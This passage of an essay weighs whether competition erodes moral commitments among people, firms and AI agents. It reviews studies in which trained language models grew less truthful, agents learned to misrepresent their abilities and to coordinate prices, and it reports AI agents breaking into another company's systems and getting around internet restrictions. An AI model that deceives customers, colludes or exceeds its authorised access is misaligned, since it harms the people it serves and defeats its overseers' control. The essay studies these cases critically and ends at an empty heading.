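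The dream time could end even without digital minds. Bostrom mentions the Hutterites, a Christian sect that opposes birth control and whose women have had nine children on average. If all the children stayed in the sect and had equally large families, its numbers would grow 4.5-fold each generation. It would go from one person in a million to half the population in about nine generations, provided everyone else only replaced themselves. As with the Quiverfull movement, many children would probably leave, and land would run short, but the example shows how few generations it might take for the dream time to end.

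Copying could shorten those generations to days. Suppose a community of digital minds shares its income equally, and each member's income starts at 1,000 times its running cost. If the number of minds doubles every week and the economy doubles every year, each member's income falls to subsistence in about ten weeks. Starting at a million times the running cost extends this to only about twenty weeks. Even a very high starting income therefore gives agents little protection if they share it with every new copy.

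A shortage of processors would soon slow the copying, but it would also reduce the minds' slack, because each would have to run more slowly or pay more for computing time.

Equal sharing matters more to this result than the speed of copying. An agent that owns its processors and power supply doesn't become poorer when a stranger makes a billion copies of itself. If ten billion people owned equal parts of the Sun's output, each would have about 1,900 times as much power as humanity now uses. Any of them could support an enormous number of happy workers with a tiny fraction of that power, as long as nobody could take the rest.

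The form of the endowment also matters, because agents that multiply will bid up the price of energy and processors, and someone who lives on a fixed sum of money may eventually be unable to afford either. Owning a power station is safer than owning enough money to buy its electricity for a century at today's prices, but a government can still tax the station and a stronger rival can seize it. Bostrom's doubts about secure property therefore apply to slack as well as to an agent's share.

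Moral agents must also limit their numbers. If the honest firm promises every digital worker a good life, each new worker uses up some of the firm's slack. It can keep the promise by creating no more workers than it can support. Its rival may then have a larger workforce, but the honest firm can survive on what it owns if it doesn't need to match the rival's growth. Limiting copying at both firms would require coordination.

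Some spare capacity would survive even among pure maximizers. In the simplest model of a queue, the average time from a customer's request to its completion is the average job time divided by the fraction of time the server is idle. If processors are busy 80 per cent of the time, this is five times as long as the work itself takes. At 95 per cent, it is twenty times as long. A firm that needs to answer quickly will therefore leave some processors idle. The honest firm could let its workers use those processors for play, as long as they stopped when a customer called. This would cost the firm only what another user would have paid for the same interruptible time.

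### Who owns the surplus

Competition can remove an agent's slack without destroying the surplus that provided it. When the price of a set of accounts fell from 100 to 91, the honest firm lost 9 that it could have spent on its workers, but its customers gained the same amount. Customers who care about digital workers can pay the firm a little extra to look after its workers, while customers who are pure maximizers will invest the saving in growth.

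Competition among workers also moves their surplus to whoever owns a scarce resource they need. Suppose a digital worker's output is worth 10 a day and its electricity costs 1. If anyone can copy such a worker freely but processors are scarce, workers will bid up the rent of a processor until it reaches 9. They are then left with only enough to pay for electricity, however productive they are, and the processor's owner receives the rest. Many poor digital minds could therefore exist alongside a few owners with more slack than anyone has today.

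Whether moral commitments survive therefore depends partly on who owns the scarce resources. The honest firm can give part of the 9 back to its workers and still cover its costs if it owns its processors, but not if it rents them from a pure maximizer. An economy in which every worker and every rented firm barely breaks even could still support art, leisure and welfare if the owners of its scarce resources want them.

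An owner that spends its surplus on moral commitments is still at a disadvantage to a pure maximizer, so its share of resources keeps falling until every resource has an owner and property is secure.

The number of owners also matters. Suppose each owner independently has a one in five chance of caring about digital workers. With ten owners, there is an 11 per cent chance that none cares, in which case no digital worker gets anything beyond what makes it productive. With a thousand owners, about 200 will almost certainly care. But if all thousand keep competing, a handicap of 1 per cent is enough to eliminate those 200, although among ten owners its effect would be hard to distinguish from luck.

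## What markets and AI agents show so far

A firm facing competition may keep a moral commitment and lose market share, still care but act on the commitment less often, or stop caring. Most studies of people, firms and AI agents measure what competitors do, so they rarely show whether anyone's values have changed. None of the AI studies runs long enough to show what share each kind of agent would eventually hold.

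### Owners who pay for a clear conscience

In *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, Shleifer (2004) argues that people often blame greed for conduct that competition has spread. He assumes that firm owners value ethical behaviour but, as with most things people buy, want more of it when they are richer. If one firm hires children, who cost less than adults even after allowing for their lower output, and cuts its price, other firms have to cut theirs, and their owners' incomes fall. Those owners are then less willing to pay extra for adult workers, so some of them hire children too.

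This can happen well before a firm is in danger. The honest accounting firm in the earlier example had to cut its welfare budget once its margin fell from 12 to 3. The kind of owner Shleifer describes might start cutting when the margin fell to 11. The owner cares about the workers as much as before but has less money to divide between them and everything else.

Shleifer expects competition between firms to spread bribery only when it lowers their costs. An importer who bribes a customs officer to overlook a tariff pays less than an honest importer. Both parties to the bribe gain, so neither reports it, and competitors have to copy the practice or lose business. A trader who has to bribe an official for a permit he is already legally entitled to pays more than he should, and has good reason to complain. Shleifer attributes the spread of this second kind of bribery to senior officials in some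 countries who auction off government posts. Honest candidates can't afford the price because they won't collect bribes to cover it, so they lose their share of the jobs even though they behave as they always did.

His other examples are executive pay, misleading company accounts and the commercial activities of universities. During the technology bubble, a firm that exaggerated its earnings could raise money more cheaply than an honest one, and some young firms might not have survived without creative accounting. Shareholders may also have been willing to overpay managers who were good at inflating the share price.

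Shleifer doubts that persuasion can do much against this pressure. Protesters could influence Nike because its brand earned it more than it needed to stay in business, but a subcontractor with no such surplus can't survive while it waits for customers to care who made their shoes. Wealthy universities can likewise resist the pressure longer than poor ones. This fits the earlier argument that slack protects commitments.

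Yet Shleifer expects competition to improve behaviour in the long run, because it makes societies richer, and richer people are willing to pay more for ethical conduct and for governments that enforce it. Their moral views may also become less tribal. This reasoning applies only to owners who value ethical conduct and whose incomes rise, so it doesn't extend to pure maximizers or to digital minds that earn only their running costs. Shleifer's five cases illustrate how competition can spread unethical conduct, but they don't measure how large the effect is.

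In *The Morality of Markets*, Dewatripont and Tirole (2022) dispute the general claim that competition erodes ethics, and with it the excuse "if I don't do it, someone else will". In their theoretical model, intense competition does not crowd out the ethics of suppliers who care about the consequences of what they do. But it may lower the standards of highly ethical suppliers and non-profit organisations, which might then need protection. The honest accounting firm looks more like one of these exceptions than like an ordinary profitable supplier.

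### The price of prejudice

Shleifer's mechanism is closely related to one in Gary Becker's *The Economics of Discrimination* (1957). Becker treated prejudice as something an employer pays for. An employer who turns away capable women and hires men at higher wages pays more for the same work. A rival without the prejudice can hire those women, charge less and grow faster. Competition therefore puts employers with costly preferences at a disadvantage, whether those preferences are prejudiced or kind.

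Black and Strahan (2001) tested this idea in *The Division of Spoils* by studying American banks after states removed rules that had shielded them from competition. Men's wages in banking fell by about 12 per cent and women's by 3 per cent, and women came to hold a larger share of managerial jobs. They concluded that the protected banks had shared their extra profits mainly with men.

*Importing Equality?* (Black and Brainerd, 2004) compared American manufacturing industries dominated by a few firms with those that were already competitive. Growing imports narrowed the unexplained part of the pay gap between men and women more in the concentrated industries, where firms had been better able to afford discrimination.

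Both studies measure behaviour, so a bank manager who promoted more women after deregulation may have been as prejudiced as before. Wage bargaining could also account for part of the change. Still, the results suggest that competition can wear away an expensive preference within years or decades. This is good when the preference is unjust, but lower-cost competitors would put the same pressure on an owner who paid workers extra out of kindness.

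### Ten euros or a mouse

Laboratory experiments can test whether taking part in a market changes how people treat a third party. In the best-known one, *Morals and Markets* (Falk and Szech, 2013), participants chose between receiving money and saving the life of a real mouse. The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would otherwise have been killed, and the experimenters bought and cared for those that participants saved.

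In an experiment by Falk and Szech, described in Discover's *Markets Make Us Less Moral*, 46 per cent of the 124 people who decided alone accepted €10 and let a mouse die. Other participants traded in pairs. The experimenters entrusted a mouse to the seller, who could sell it to a buyer for up to €20. If they made a deal, the mouse died. If they didn't, neither got any money. In these pairs, 72 per cent of sellers were willing to trade for €10 or less, as were about 76 per cent in a larger market with several buyers and sellers. Falk and Szech concluded that markets erode moral values.

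Breyer and Weimann (2014), in *Of Morals, Markets and Mice*, called this reading unfounded and argued that the results should be interpreted in exactly the opposite way. A later experiment exposed a flaw in the comparison. In the original study, people who decided alone made one choice, but those in the market traded for ten rounds, so the market might not have caused the difference.

Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, separated the two explanations. They replaced the mouse with a donation of 60 Swiss francs, enough for an operation on a leprosy patient in India. Two participants could share 20 francs, but if they took the money, the patient got nothing. In the market version the pair bargained over the split, and in the other, one of them decided for both. Some groups did this once and others ten times. The choice was clearly a moral one,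 since 61 of 62 people in a separate group expected most others to call taking the money inappropriate.

The table gives the percentage of participants who were willing to take 10 francs or less and let the donation lapse:

| | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| One person decides | 41.2% | 69.4% |
| Market | 41.8% | 74.5% |

In a single round, bargaining and deciding alone produced almost the same result, and the five-point gap between the ten-round groups could easily be chance. Repetition made a large difference in both settings. When Bartling and colleagues compared only people who decided alone once with people who bargained over ten rounds, as Falk and Szech had in effect done, they reproduced the original finding almost exactly.

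Part of the effect of repetition comes from the scoring. Both teams classified people by the lowest price they accepted in any of the ten rounds, so one lapse counted as much as ten. When Bartling and colleagues used each person's median price instead, about 57 per cent fell into the willing group in both settings, which is still more than in a single round but much less than 70 per cent.

About 40 per cent of the participants who decided alone for ten rounds named the same price every time, and they were no more willing to take the money than people who chose once. The others met a similar standard in their best round and then fell below it in another. Bartling and colleagues suggest that participants may have treated a good deed as permission for a later bad one, though they did not design the experiment to test this.

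Their result matters for agents that face the same temptation many times. An agent that gives in 1 per cent of the time has about a 10 per cent chance of giving in at least once in ten rounds, and is almost certain to in a thousand. An AI agent that handles thousands of customers a day therefore needs to resist temptation far more reliably than a person who makes the same choice once a year.

These experiments test behaviour over about an hour. A participant who gave up money in one round could bargain just as well in the next, because nobody used earlier profits to buy up the market. The experiments therefore don't show what would happen if generous traders lost capital and selfish ones gained it. Bartling and colleagues also leave open whether other kinds of market erode morals.

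### Forty-five tests of the same question

Results like these depend heavily on how the experiment is designed. In *Competition and moral behavior*, Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023) asked independent research teams to design online experiments on whether competition affects moral behaviour. They ran 45 of the designs with 18,123 randomly assigned participants. About half the designs measured cheating or deception, and most of the rest measured gifts to charity or to other participants.

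On average, competition made behaviour slightly less moral, by 0.085 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.022 to 0.147). With an effect of this size, a person drawn at random from the competitive groups would have behaved less morally than one drawn from the other groups about 52 times in 100, compared with 50 if competition had no effect.

The results differed between designs by more than chance would explain. Eight designs produced at least suggestive evidence that competition made behaviour worse, and two showed that it made behaviour better. The true effect varied between designs with a standard deviation of about 0.18, twice the size of the average effect. If the effects follow a bell curve, competition improves behaviour in nearly a third of possible designs of this kind. The teams' ratings of each other's designs did not predict which ones would show a larger effect.

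This is good evidence against any simple rule that competing makes people immoral, but it tells us much less about selection. Losing a tenth of its growth is a large handicap for a firm, even if its managers behave no worse in a laboratory contest. A small average change in conduct could also matter a lot if the worst-behaved competitors received most of the next round's capital.

### Training language models to win customers

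Developers can change an AI agent's behaviour far more directly than a market can change a person's. *Do the Rewards Justify the Means?* (Pan et al., 2023) introduced an early test, the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, which consists of 134 text-based adventure games with labels for deception, harm and the pursuit of power. Agents that aimed for the highest score tended to act less ethically, but Pan and colleagues could also steer agents towards less harmful play, and they found that an agent could be both competent and moral. The games' writers decided in advance what earned points, and the agents had no rivals.

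El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, added an audience and an opponent. They had two small language models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, sell products, campaign for political candidates and write social media posts about the news. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages. Twenty simulated people, played by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, commented on both and picked the better one.

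El and Zou then trained each model in two ways. One method taught it to imitate the messages that most of the audience preferred. The other, called text feedback, also taught it to predict the audience's comments. They tested the trained models on new products, candidates and stories, and used the larger model GPT-4o to look for false claims and other harmful content. They had instructed the models to stay truthful.

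The table shows the results of text feedback. The gain is how far the trained model's win rate against its untrained version exceeded 50 per cent, in percentage points. The last two columns give the percentage of messages that contained misrepresentation (for sales) or disinformation (for the other tasks).

| Task and model | Gain in win rate | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
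| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

In five of the six rows, the model became more successful and less truthful. One trained model claimed that a watch case was made of silicone, though the product description never mentioned silicone. Another changed the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. Populist campaign messages and encouragement of unsafe behaviour also became more common. In the last row, Llama won more readers while spreading less disinformation.

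The relative increases sound larger than the absolute ones. The abstract pairs a 6.3 per cent rise in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. The method that raised sales by 6.3 per cent raised misrepresentation by 5.7 per cent. Even the 14 per cent rise is only about three more misleading pitches in a set of 1,024. GPT-4o's verdicts on the untrained model's pitches varied by more than that between runs. Qwen's social media disinformation rose much more clearly, from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49.

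These figures also put a rough limit on how much the additional falsehoods contributed to success. If every additional misleading pitch by Llama had turned a certain defeat into a certain victory, those pitches would explain about 0.3 of the 5.9 points it gained, by the author's arithmetic. The model could apparently have won most of those customers without them. For Qwen's posts the limit is 3.1 of 7.5 points, so honesty could have been a much larger handicap there. The calculation leaves out exaggerations that GPT-4o didn't count as false, such as a vague promise of "high-quality materials".

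El and Zou also tested the trained Llama model's sales pitches on human readers, who preferred them in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56 per cent. This closely matches the model's success with simulated customers. When they repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, education, income and similar facts instead of life stories, the results supported their conclusion less well. Misrepresentation and populism rose again, but election disinformation did not change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly.

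The experiment shows that developers can make a model less truthful by training it to please an audience, even if nobody asks it to lie. This change in behaviour doesn't establish that the models came to value winning or to care less about truth, because they may have learned only which phrases readers like. The experiment also didn't involve selection among independent agents. El and Zou trained one model to raise a score, and no honest competitor lost money, closed or gave up its processors to a dishonest one.

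### Agents that can go bankrupt

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) let some agents fail and others multiply. Each population had twenty agents that ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and solved the same arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. The agents differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. Every agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for each answer. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, using a reworded copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable agents.

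In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units, and the share of correct answers rose from 37 to 94 per cent. In the other, errors cost nothing, but agents paid one unit for every token (roughly a short word) they wrote. Their answers became shorter, and some later prompts included instructions to be a "silent calculator" or not to write a single word. Accuracy fell from 37 to 10 per cent. Writing out the steps of a calculation helps a model get it right, so selection for short answers also removed most of the correct ones.

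The agents could not have planned this, because Pilgrim and colleagues never told them how the market paid, what their balance was or whether their answers were right. The model that reworded the prompts was not given this information either. To check whether the rewording alone changed accuracy, the team removed and replaced agents at random in other populations. Accuracy there rose to 67 per cent, although with only ten runs the rise could have been chance. The fall to 10 per cent therefore came from selection.

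This is the most direct evidence so far that a market can eliminate AI agents with a useful but unrewarded trait. In eight of the ten runs with a charge for tokens, every surviving agent descended from a single founder. Each agent's instructions stayed the same for as long as it lasted, so the population changed because some types lost their share. In terms of the Price equation, nearly all the selection came from agents growing or failing, while rewording of the instructions supplied the variation.

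The prices explain the result. With a fine of 500, an agent has to be right at least 80 per cent of the time to break even. With a charge for tokens, it has to answer in 100 tokens or fewer to break even. The first agents used about 309 on average, so they lost about 209 a round and at that rate would go bankrupt in the fifth round. After 25 rounds the average was still 160 tokens, so the typical agent was still losing money and the population had not reached equilibrium.

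A market that charged for both tokens and errors could have favoured either careful or terse agents. The careful agents at the end of the first market used 443 tokens and made mistakes 6 per cent of the time, while the terse ones in the second used 160 and made mistakes 90 per cent of the time. By the author's arithmetic, the careful agents would do better if the average charge per error were more than about 337. With a fine of 500, customers would have to catch about two thirds of all mistakes. Below that rate, careless accountants would drive out careful ones, even though customers wanted correct accounts and sometimes punished errors.

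Pilgrim and colleagues' result supports the claim that selection can act on AI agents without anyone intending it, but it doesn't show that honesty or kindness would use as many of an agent's tokens as careful arithmetic does. Accuracy in arithmetic isn't a moral commitment, and these agents never traded, talked or made promises. The researchers left out such dealings so that selection would be the only force at work.

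Pilgrim and colleagues also describe two studies from 2026 in which agents deal with one another. In one, by Ying and co-authors, agents bid for contracts, review their results and then rewrite their own instructions. They learned to misrepresent their abilities, which won them more contracts. No agent had to go out of business for this to happen, so the study tests how agents change their own behaviour under competition. In the other, Tian found that two agents could coordinate their prices when an AI system gave both strategic advice. Competitors can thus learn to compete less, which leaves their customers worse off.

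### Where cooperation spread

Earlier experiments had shown that selection doesn't always favour the most selfish agents. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), groups of twelve agents played a game in which one agent gives away part of its resources and another receives twice that amount. No two agents met twice, so a donor could not expect the recipient to return the favour. But donors could see how recipients had treated others, so they could reward generous agents and punish stingy ones.

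In an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes, the richest half of each group of agents survived after twelve rounds. New agents replaced the rest and read the survivors' strategies before planning their own. Over ten generations, groups running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet grew more cooperative and did best. Groups running Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash came second, though cooperation among them did not rise reliably, and groups running OpenAI's GPT-4o became more distrustful. When agents could pay to punish others, only the Claude groups used this to earn more.

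The Claude agents developed increasingly detailed rules for dealing with freeloaders, including checks on how a recipient's past partners had behaved. They needed such information to meet the earlier break-even condition, qb > c, where q is now the chance of knowing a recipient's record. Recipients in this game gain twice what donors give up, so conditional generosity can resist simple freeloaders only if donors know the record more than half the time.

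The experiment tests both behaviour and survival, but it can't show that a cooperative model would drive out an uncooperative one, because each group ran on a single model and no Claude group competed with a GPT-4o group. Results also differed between runs of the same model. Pilgrim and colleagues point out that new agents might have grown more generous for reasons unrelated to selection, since the experiment had no comparison group in which survival was random. Every agent also had instructions to end with as many units as possible, so its generosity may have been a way to gain units. All three models are now old, and newer ones might rank differently.

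Competition has improved other outcomes too. Vallinder and Hughes mention a 2024 simulation by Zhao and co-authors in which AI-run restaurants in a virtual town competed for customers and received their feedback, and product quality rose. Accuracy also improved in the arithmetic market that fined mistakes. In both cases, the party harmed by bad work could notice it and penalize the seller. The leprosy patient in the Zurich experiment had no such power, and neither would the accounting firm's digital workers.

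### Restraint among AI companies

Companies that build AI agents can lose customers, staff and investment to competitors if they pause or delay a product. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets out its safety commitments. It had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

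Shleifer would expect a competitor to behave this way. A company with a significant lead can pause without falling behind, while one that is level with its rivals may decide that it can't. The change weakened a promise before any emergency had tested it, much as a firm might cut its welfare budget because it expects to fall behind. It doesn't show that Anthropic's managers care less about safety. They may believe that a pause by one company would only give the lead to a less careful one, which is a version of the excuse that Dewatripont and Tirole examine.

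Close rivals do sometimes pause training. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later paused part of the training of its newest models for two weeks and, as it reported in *Path to Astra* (2026), delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused some of its higher-risk training for several weeks.

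OpenAI paused again in September, after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access. It also dropped the public release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model, planned for October. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), says the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

These decisions are better evidence of restraint than a pledge would be, because the companies gave up training time and a product. But they may not have been moral commitments that required a net sacrifice. A company whose agents attack outsiders risks lawsuits, regulation and the loss of customers, so even a company that cared only about profit might have stopped. The pauses were also short. Two weeks is about 4 per cent of a year's training time, and stopping once does not handicap a company permanently. It is too early to tell whether OpenAI lost any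 lasting market share by waiting.

Some AI executives would rather slow down together. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate across borders. Anthropic committed on its own only to the outside evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed on the need to pace the frontier and promised to match that commitment, according to the news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

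Using outside evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice for a company than slowing down, so it isn't surprising that both companies were willing to start there. Their leaders' statements suggest that they see the race at least partly as negative-sum. The statements are weak evidence of their values, though, since a joint slowdown would also help today's leading companies stay ahead of newcomers.

Not everyone wants an agreement to slow down. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, pointed to his company's own delay of a model and implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary. If Anthropic and OpenAI slowed down without Meta, Meta could decide for itself when to wait and when to catch up.

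## Whether competition can be limited, and at what price

An agreement to slow down gives an advantage to anyone who stays outside it, as Meta might if Anthropic and OpenAI slowed down together. Any attempt to protect moral commitments by limiting competition has the same problem. Bostrom's two main approaches are to keep pure maximizers from appearing, or to change what society rewards so that eudaemonic agents grow as fast as maximizers. He also asks whether an alliance could give some eudaemonic agents lasting protection.

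### Keeping pure maximizers out

Bostrom thinks a law against building dangerous AI systems would be worthwhile where it is ethical, imposes little burden and targets a clear harm, but he doesn't think such laws would be enough. A few maximizers may exist from the start, and learning could later turn other agents into them. The only sure way to prevent that would be to ban nearly all experiment and change, and he thinks a society with so little of either would be bad in itself.

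A ban on maximizers would also need a way to identify them, and regulators can't tell from a firm's accounts whether its owner is reinvesting for growth's sake or to endow a hospital later. A rule about conduct, such as a minimum welfare budget, is easier to enforce, but firms can easily satisfy it with a token payment. If the law accepts a thousandth of the surplus, firms that pay a thousandth will outgrow firms that pay a tenth almost as fast as pure maximizers would.

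After Carlsmith's 2025 talk, one audience member suggested tolerating every set of values except the pure maximizer's. Carlsmith agreed that the task would be easier if only a narrow range of values caused trouble. Another audience member pointed out that the first dangerous agents would be only partial maximizers. Carlsmith expected selection to push them closer to pure maximizing, so a society would have to restrain them too.

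### A tax that cancels the handicap

Bostrom considers a ban on outsourcing mental work to unconscious modules crude, because it would forbid the modules even where they are most productive. A tax on outsourcing and a subsidy for eudaemonic minds would keep the modules in those jobs. He doesn't want to favour eudaemonic agents in every part of the economy, because many other agents would be harmless or useful to them, as other species are to humans.

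The growth model shows how large a tax would have to be. Suppose moral agents hold a share p of all resources and have a handicap c. They grow at the rate g(1 − c), and maximizers grow at g. A government takes a fraction τ of the maximizers' growth and gives it to the moral agents to invest. The two groups grow equally fast when

g(1 − τ) = g(1 − c) + τg(1 − p)/p

The last term is the tax revenue divided by the moral agents' resources. Solving for the tax gives

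τ = cp

With a handicap of 10 per cent and a moral share of 50 per cent, the tax is 5 per cent. Both groups then grow at 95 per cent of the untaxed rate, and the moral share stays at half. If the moral share is 90 per cent, the tax rises to 9 per cent because fewer maximizers have to fund more commitments.

A law could instead require both accounting firms to spend a tenth of their surplus on their workers. Neither firm would be at a disadvantage, and twice as many workers would benefit, but the whole economy would grow at only 90 per cent of the untaxed rate.

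Subsidies also change what agents compete for. If the government pays firms to look after their workers, a pure maximizer will do it for the money, and its motives won't make the workers any worse off. But a subsidy for minds that seem conscious will lead firms to look for the cheapest machine that qualifies, whether or not it feels anything.

### How selection returns from outside

Suppose a neighbouring country consists of untaxed maximizers. It grows at g, while moral agents and maximizers in the taxed country both grow at 0.95g. The untaxed country therefore grows about 5 per cent faster, and selection resumes between the two countries.

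A local tax can still help moral agents. Suppose the two countries start at equal size and moral agents hold half the resources of the taxed one, or a quarter of the world's. The author calculates that after the untaxed country has doubled 44 times, moral agents hold about 9 per cent of the world's resources, compared with 1.6 per cent if their country had no tax. But the maximizers who pay the tax have a strong incentive to move abroad. If they all leave at the start, there is no revenue and the moral agents' share still falls to 1.6 per cent.

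This is why Bostrom thinks only a singleton could sustain such a policy. A singleton has no outside competitors, so it can give up some growth without falling behind. It would also have to keep rivals from forming inside it.

### What agreements can achieve

Independent powers might be able to agree to some of the limits on competition that a singleton could impose. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* names three conditions that could keep competition from deciding the future: a world government, strong coordination between independent powers, or technology that makes defence much easier than attack. Farming, for example, spread when none of these conditions held. Farmers got more food from each piece of land, so their numbers grew and they displaced hunter-gatherers, even though early farmers were worse nourished and had more disease. Nobody at the time could have organised a worldwide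 agreement to keep foraging.

Some communities limit competition without a ruler. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey limited the number of licences and divided their waters into numbered spots. They drew lots for a starting spot, moved along one spot each day, and policed the system themselves. Assadi suggests that each state in a treaty could deposit a large sum, which it would forfeit if it broke the terms. Rivals might also build machines together to enforce a treaty, but one side could sabotage them. In a 2015 programming contest, entrants wrote innocent-looking software to check whether an object was a real nuclear warhead. The winning program could be tricked into accepting an object with very little fissile material.

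Agreements of this kind work because everyone involved wants to avoid the same waste, but a pure maximizer will sign only if it gets at least as much as it would by competing. Suppose free competition would leave maximizers with 95.5 units of resources and moral agents with 4.5, and would destroy another 20 that a treaty would save. The maximizers would need at least 95.5 of the 120 units to sign, so the moral agents could get at most 24.5, or about a fifth. If competition would destroy nothing, the moral agents could get no more than 4.5, because anything extra would have to come from the maximizers' share.

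A pure maximizer may not consider it wasteful to burn a galaxy for extra speed. To prevent this, moral agents would have to offer it faster growth in some other way or have the power to stop it.

Moral agents might also survive a war by joining the winning coalition early and on good terms. Bostrom considers this route wasteful and risky because the fighting would divert resources to weapons, kill many of the participants, prevent useful cooperation, and might kill everyone. A victorious alliance that could permanently enforce its own rules would also be a kind of singleton, so he thinks it would be better to create one without the war.

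### What a singleton could look like

A singleton needs only some way of settling disputes at the highest level. Bostrom lists several possible forms:

- a democratic world government
- a world dictatorship
- a benevolent and overwhelmingly powerful superintelligent machine
- a stable alliance of leading powers
- a shared moral code that includes provisions for its own enforcement.

Bostrom thinks a singleton could leave most people's lives alone. It could also permit experiments, because it could still step in if one went wrong. To protect eudaemonic agents, it might limit what maximizers can own, subsidise worthwhile activities, or ban the creation of the most dangerous minds.

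Distance would make enforcement harder once the singleton settled other stars. Bostrom proposes giving every probe a basic desire to obey the singleton's laws, including a law that its successors must share this desire. Checks would improve with technology, so the chance of a defection in each generation would approach zero, but it would have to do so quickly. If the chance is 1/n per cent in the nth generation, a defection is certain eventually, whereas if it is 1/n² per cent, the total chance stays below 2 per cent.

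States might form a singleton gradually through treaties, perhaps after a series of disasters. Assadi also considers conquest by a country whose economy suddenly outgrows the others. The industrial revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1 per cent to about 15 per cent, and a similar jump today might take the United States or China from 15 per cent to 95. But no state has ever ruled the whole world. Even a world state that lasted a million years would rule for only a tiny part of the time that Earth can still support life.

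### Alexander's gardener

In *Meditations on Moloch*, Alexander argues that only a "Gardener over the entire universe" can stop competition from eroding everything people value, and he hopes that a superintelligent AI could be that gardener. Carlsmith examines the proposal in an essay from his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*. He notes that Alexander warns that with perfect coordination from above "you risk Stalin", and that Alexander calls the choice between central control and free competition a really hard problem. Alexander still chooses the gardener in the end, and Carlsmith concludes that Alexander is willing to take a substantial risk of a Stalin.

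Alexander's case is strong because a good example or a voluntary promise can't restrain a competitor that doesn't care. If even one such competitor can outgrow everyone else, someone must have the power to stop it.

Carlsmith shares much of this worry, but he points out that the same reasoning can lead anyone to seek total control, because every agent trusts its own values most. People who fear an AI that wants to rule the universe may end up wanting to rule it themselves, and see nothing wrong with the AI's plan except its values. He thinks describing politics as a contest between value systems makes it easy to forget what people have learned from tyranny about individual rights, open societies and checks on power.

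Control is also hard to confine to its original purpose. Yudkowsky once gave destroying all the world's AI chips as an example of the kind of act that might prevent an AI catastrophe, though he said he didn't advocate it. Carlsmith asks what else someone with that much power could do.

### What control could cost

The most obvious danger is tyranny. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan's warning that a worldwide totalitarian state might be unusually stable. Its rulers would have no freer or richer neighbour to compare themselves with, and their economy and science could stagnate without falling behind anyone. Stagnation might even help them, because forbidding all change is easier than working out which changes threaten the regime.

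Hanson has long feared that a world government would decay, destroy its own civilisation or forbid space settlement. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, he adds the danger of a government that works well but has bad goals. He has in mind a government run by futarchy, a system he invented in which people choose goals and use betting markets to pick the policies most likely to achieve them. If such a government's goal were to last as long as possible while pleasing its residents, it might suppress every rival while its population slowly shrank towards extinction. One reader doubted that a world government was coming, since the European Union, the United Nations and similar bodies seem to be getting weaker.

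In his 2025 talk, Carlsmith warned that people who support central control tend to imagine their favourite version, but may get a much worse one. A mediocre controller might behave like an old monopoly or guild and keep out anyone with a better idea. The controller would also have to deal with competition at every level, including between government departments, and he isn't sure this is possible.

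Whether the risk is worth taking depends on how badly moral agents would do without a controller. Suppose a good controller would preserve their half of all resources, while free competition would last for 44 doublings. The table gives the author's calculation of how likely a good controller must be for the attempt to be worthwhile, counting only the resources moral agents hold and assigning no value to those the maximizers hold.

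| Handicap | Moral share under free competition | Chance needed if a bad controller is worth nothing | Chance needed if it is as bad as a good one is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 42% | 85% | 92% |
| 5% | 18% | 36% | 68% |
| 10% | 4.5% | 9% | 55% |
| 20% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 50% |

With a handicap of 1 per cent, central control is worth attempting only if it is very likely to go well. With a handicap of 10 per cent, even a risky attempt may be worthwhile if failure would only leave the future empty. But if failure could mean permanent oppression or vast suffering, the attempt must be more likely than not to succeed, however large the handicap.

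### Meeting outsiders

Someone in Carlsmith's audience asked whether a civilisation that had limited competition at home would lose to aliens who hadn't. Carlsmith agreed that it would lose to full-grown maximizers or be drawn into a wasteful arms race with them. But he thinks the most natural explanation for why we see no aliens is that life is extremely rare, so there may be nobody within reach. In Hanson's model, however, expanding civilisations have already filled about half the universe, and our descendants would meet them in about a billion years.

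A singleton on Earth would therefore solve the problem only until it met another civilisation, and the two would then have to coordinate or compete. It could prepare by settling and fortifying its own region. It would lose little territory by starting late. If it has a billion years to expand at close to the speed of light, a delay of a million years reduces the volume it can reach by about 0.3 per cent. A rule that permanently forbade settlement or military research could handicap it much more than a delay.

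### Time to decide

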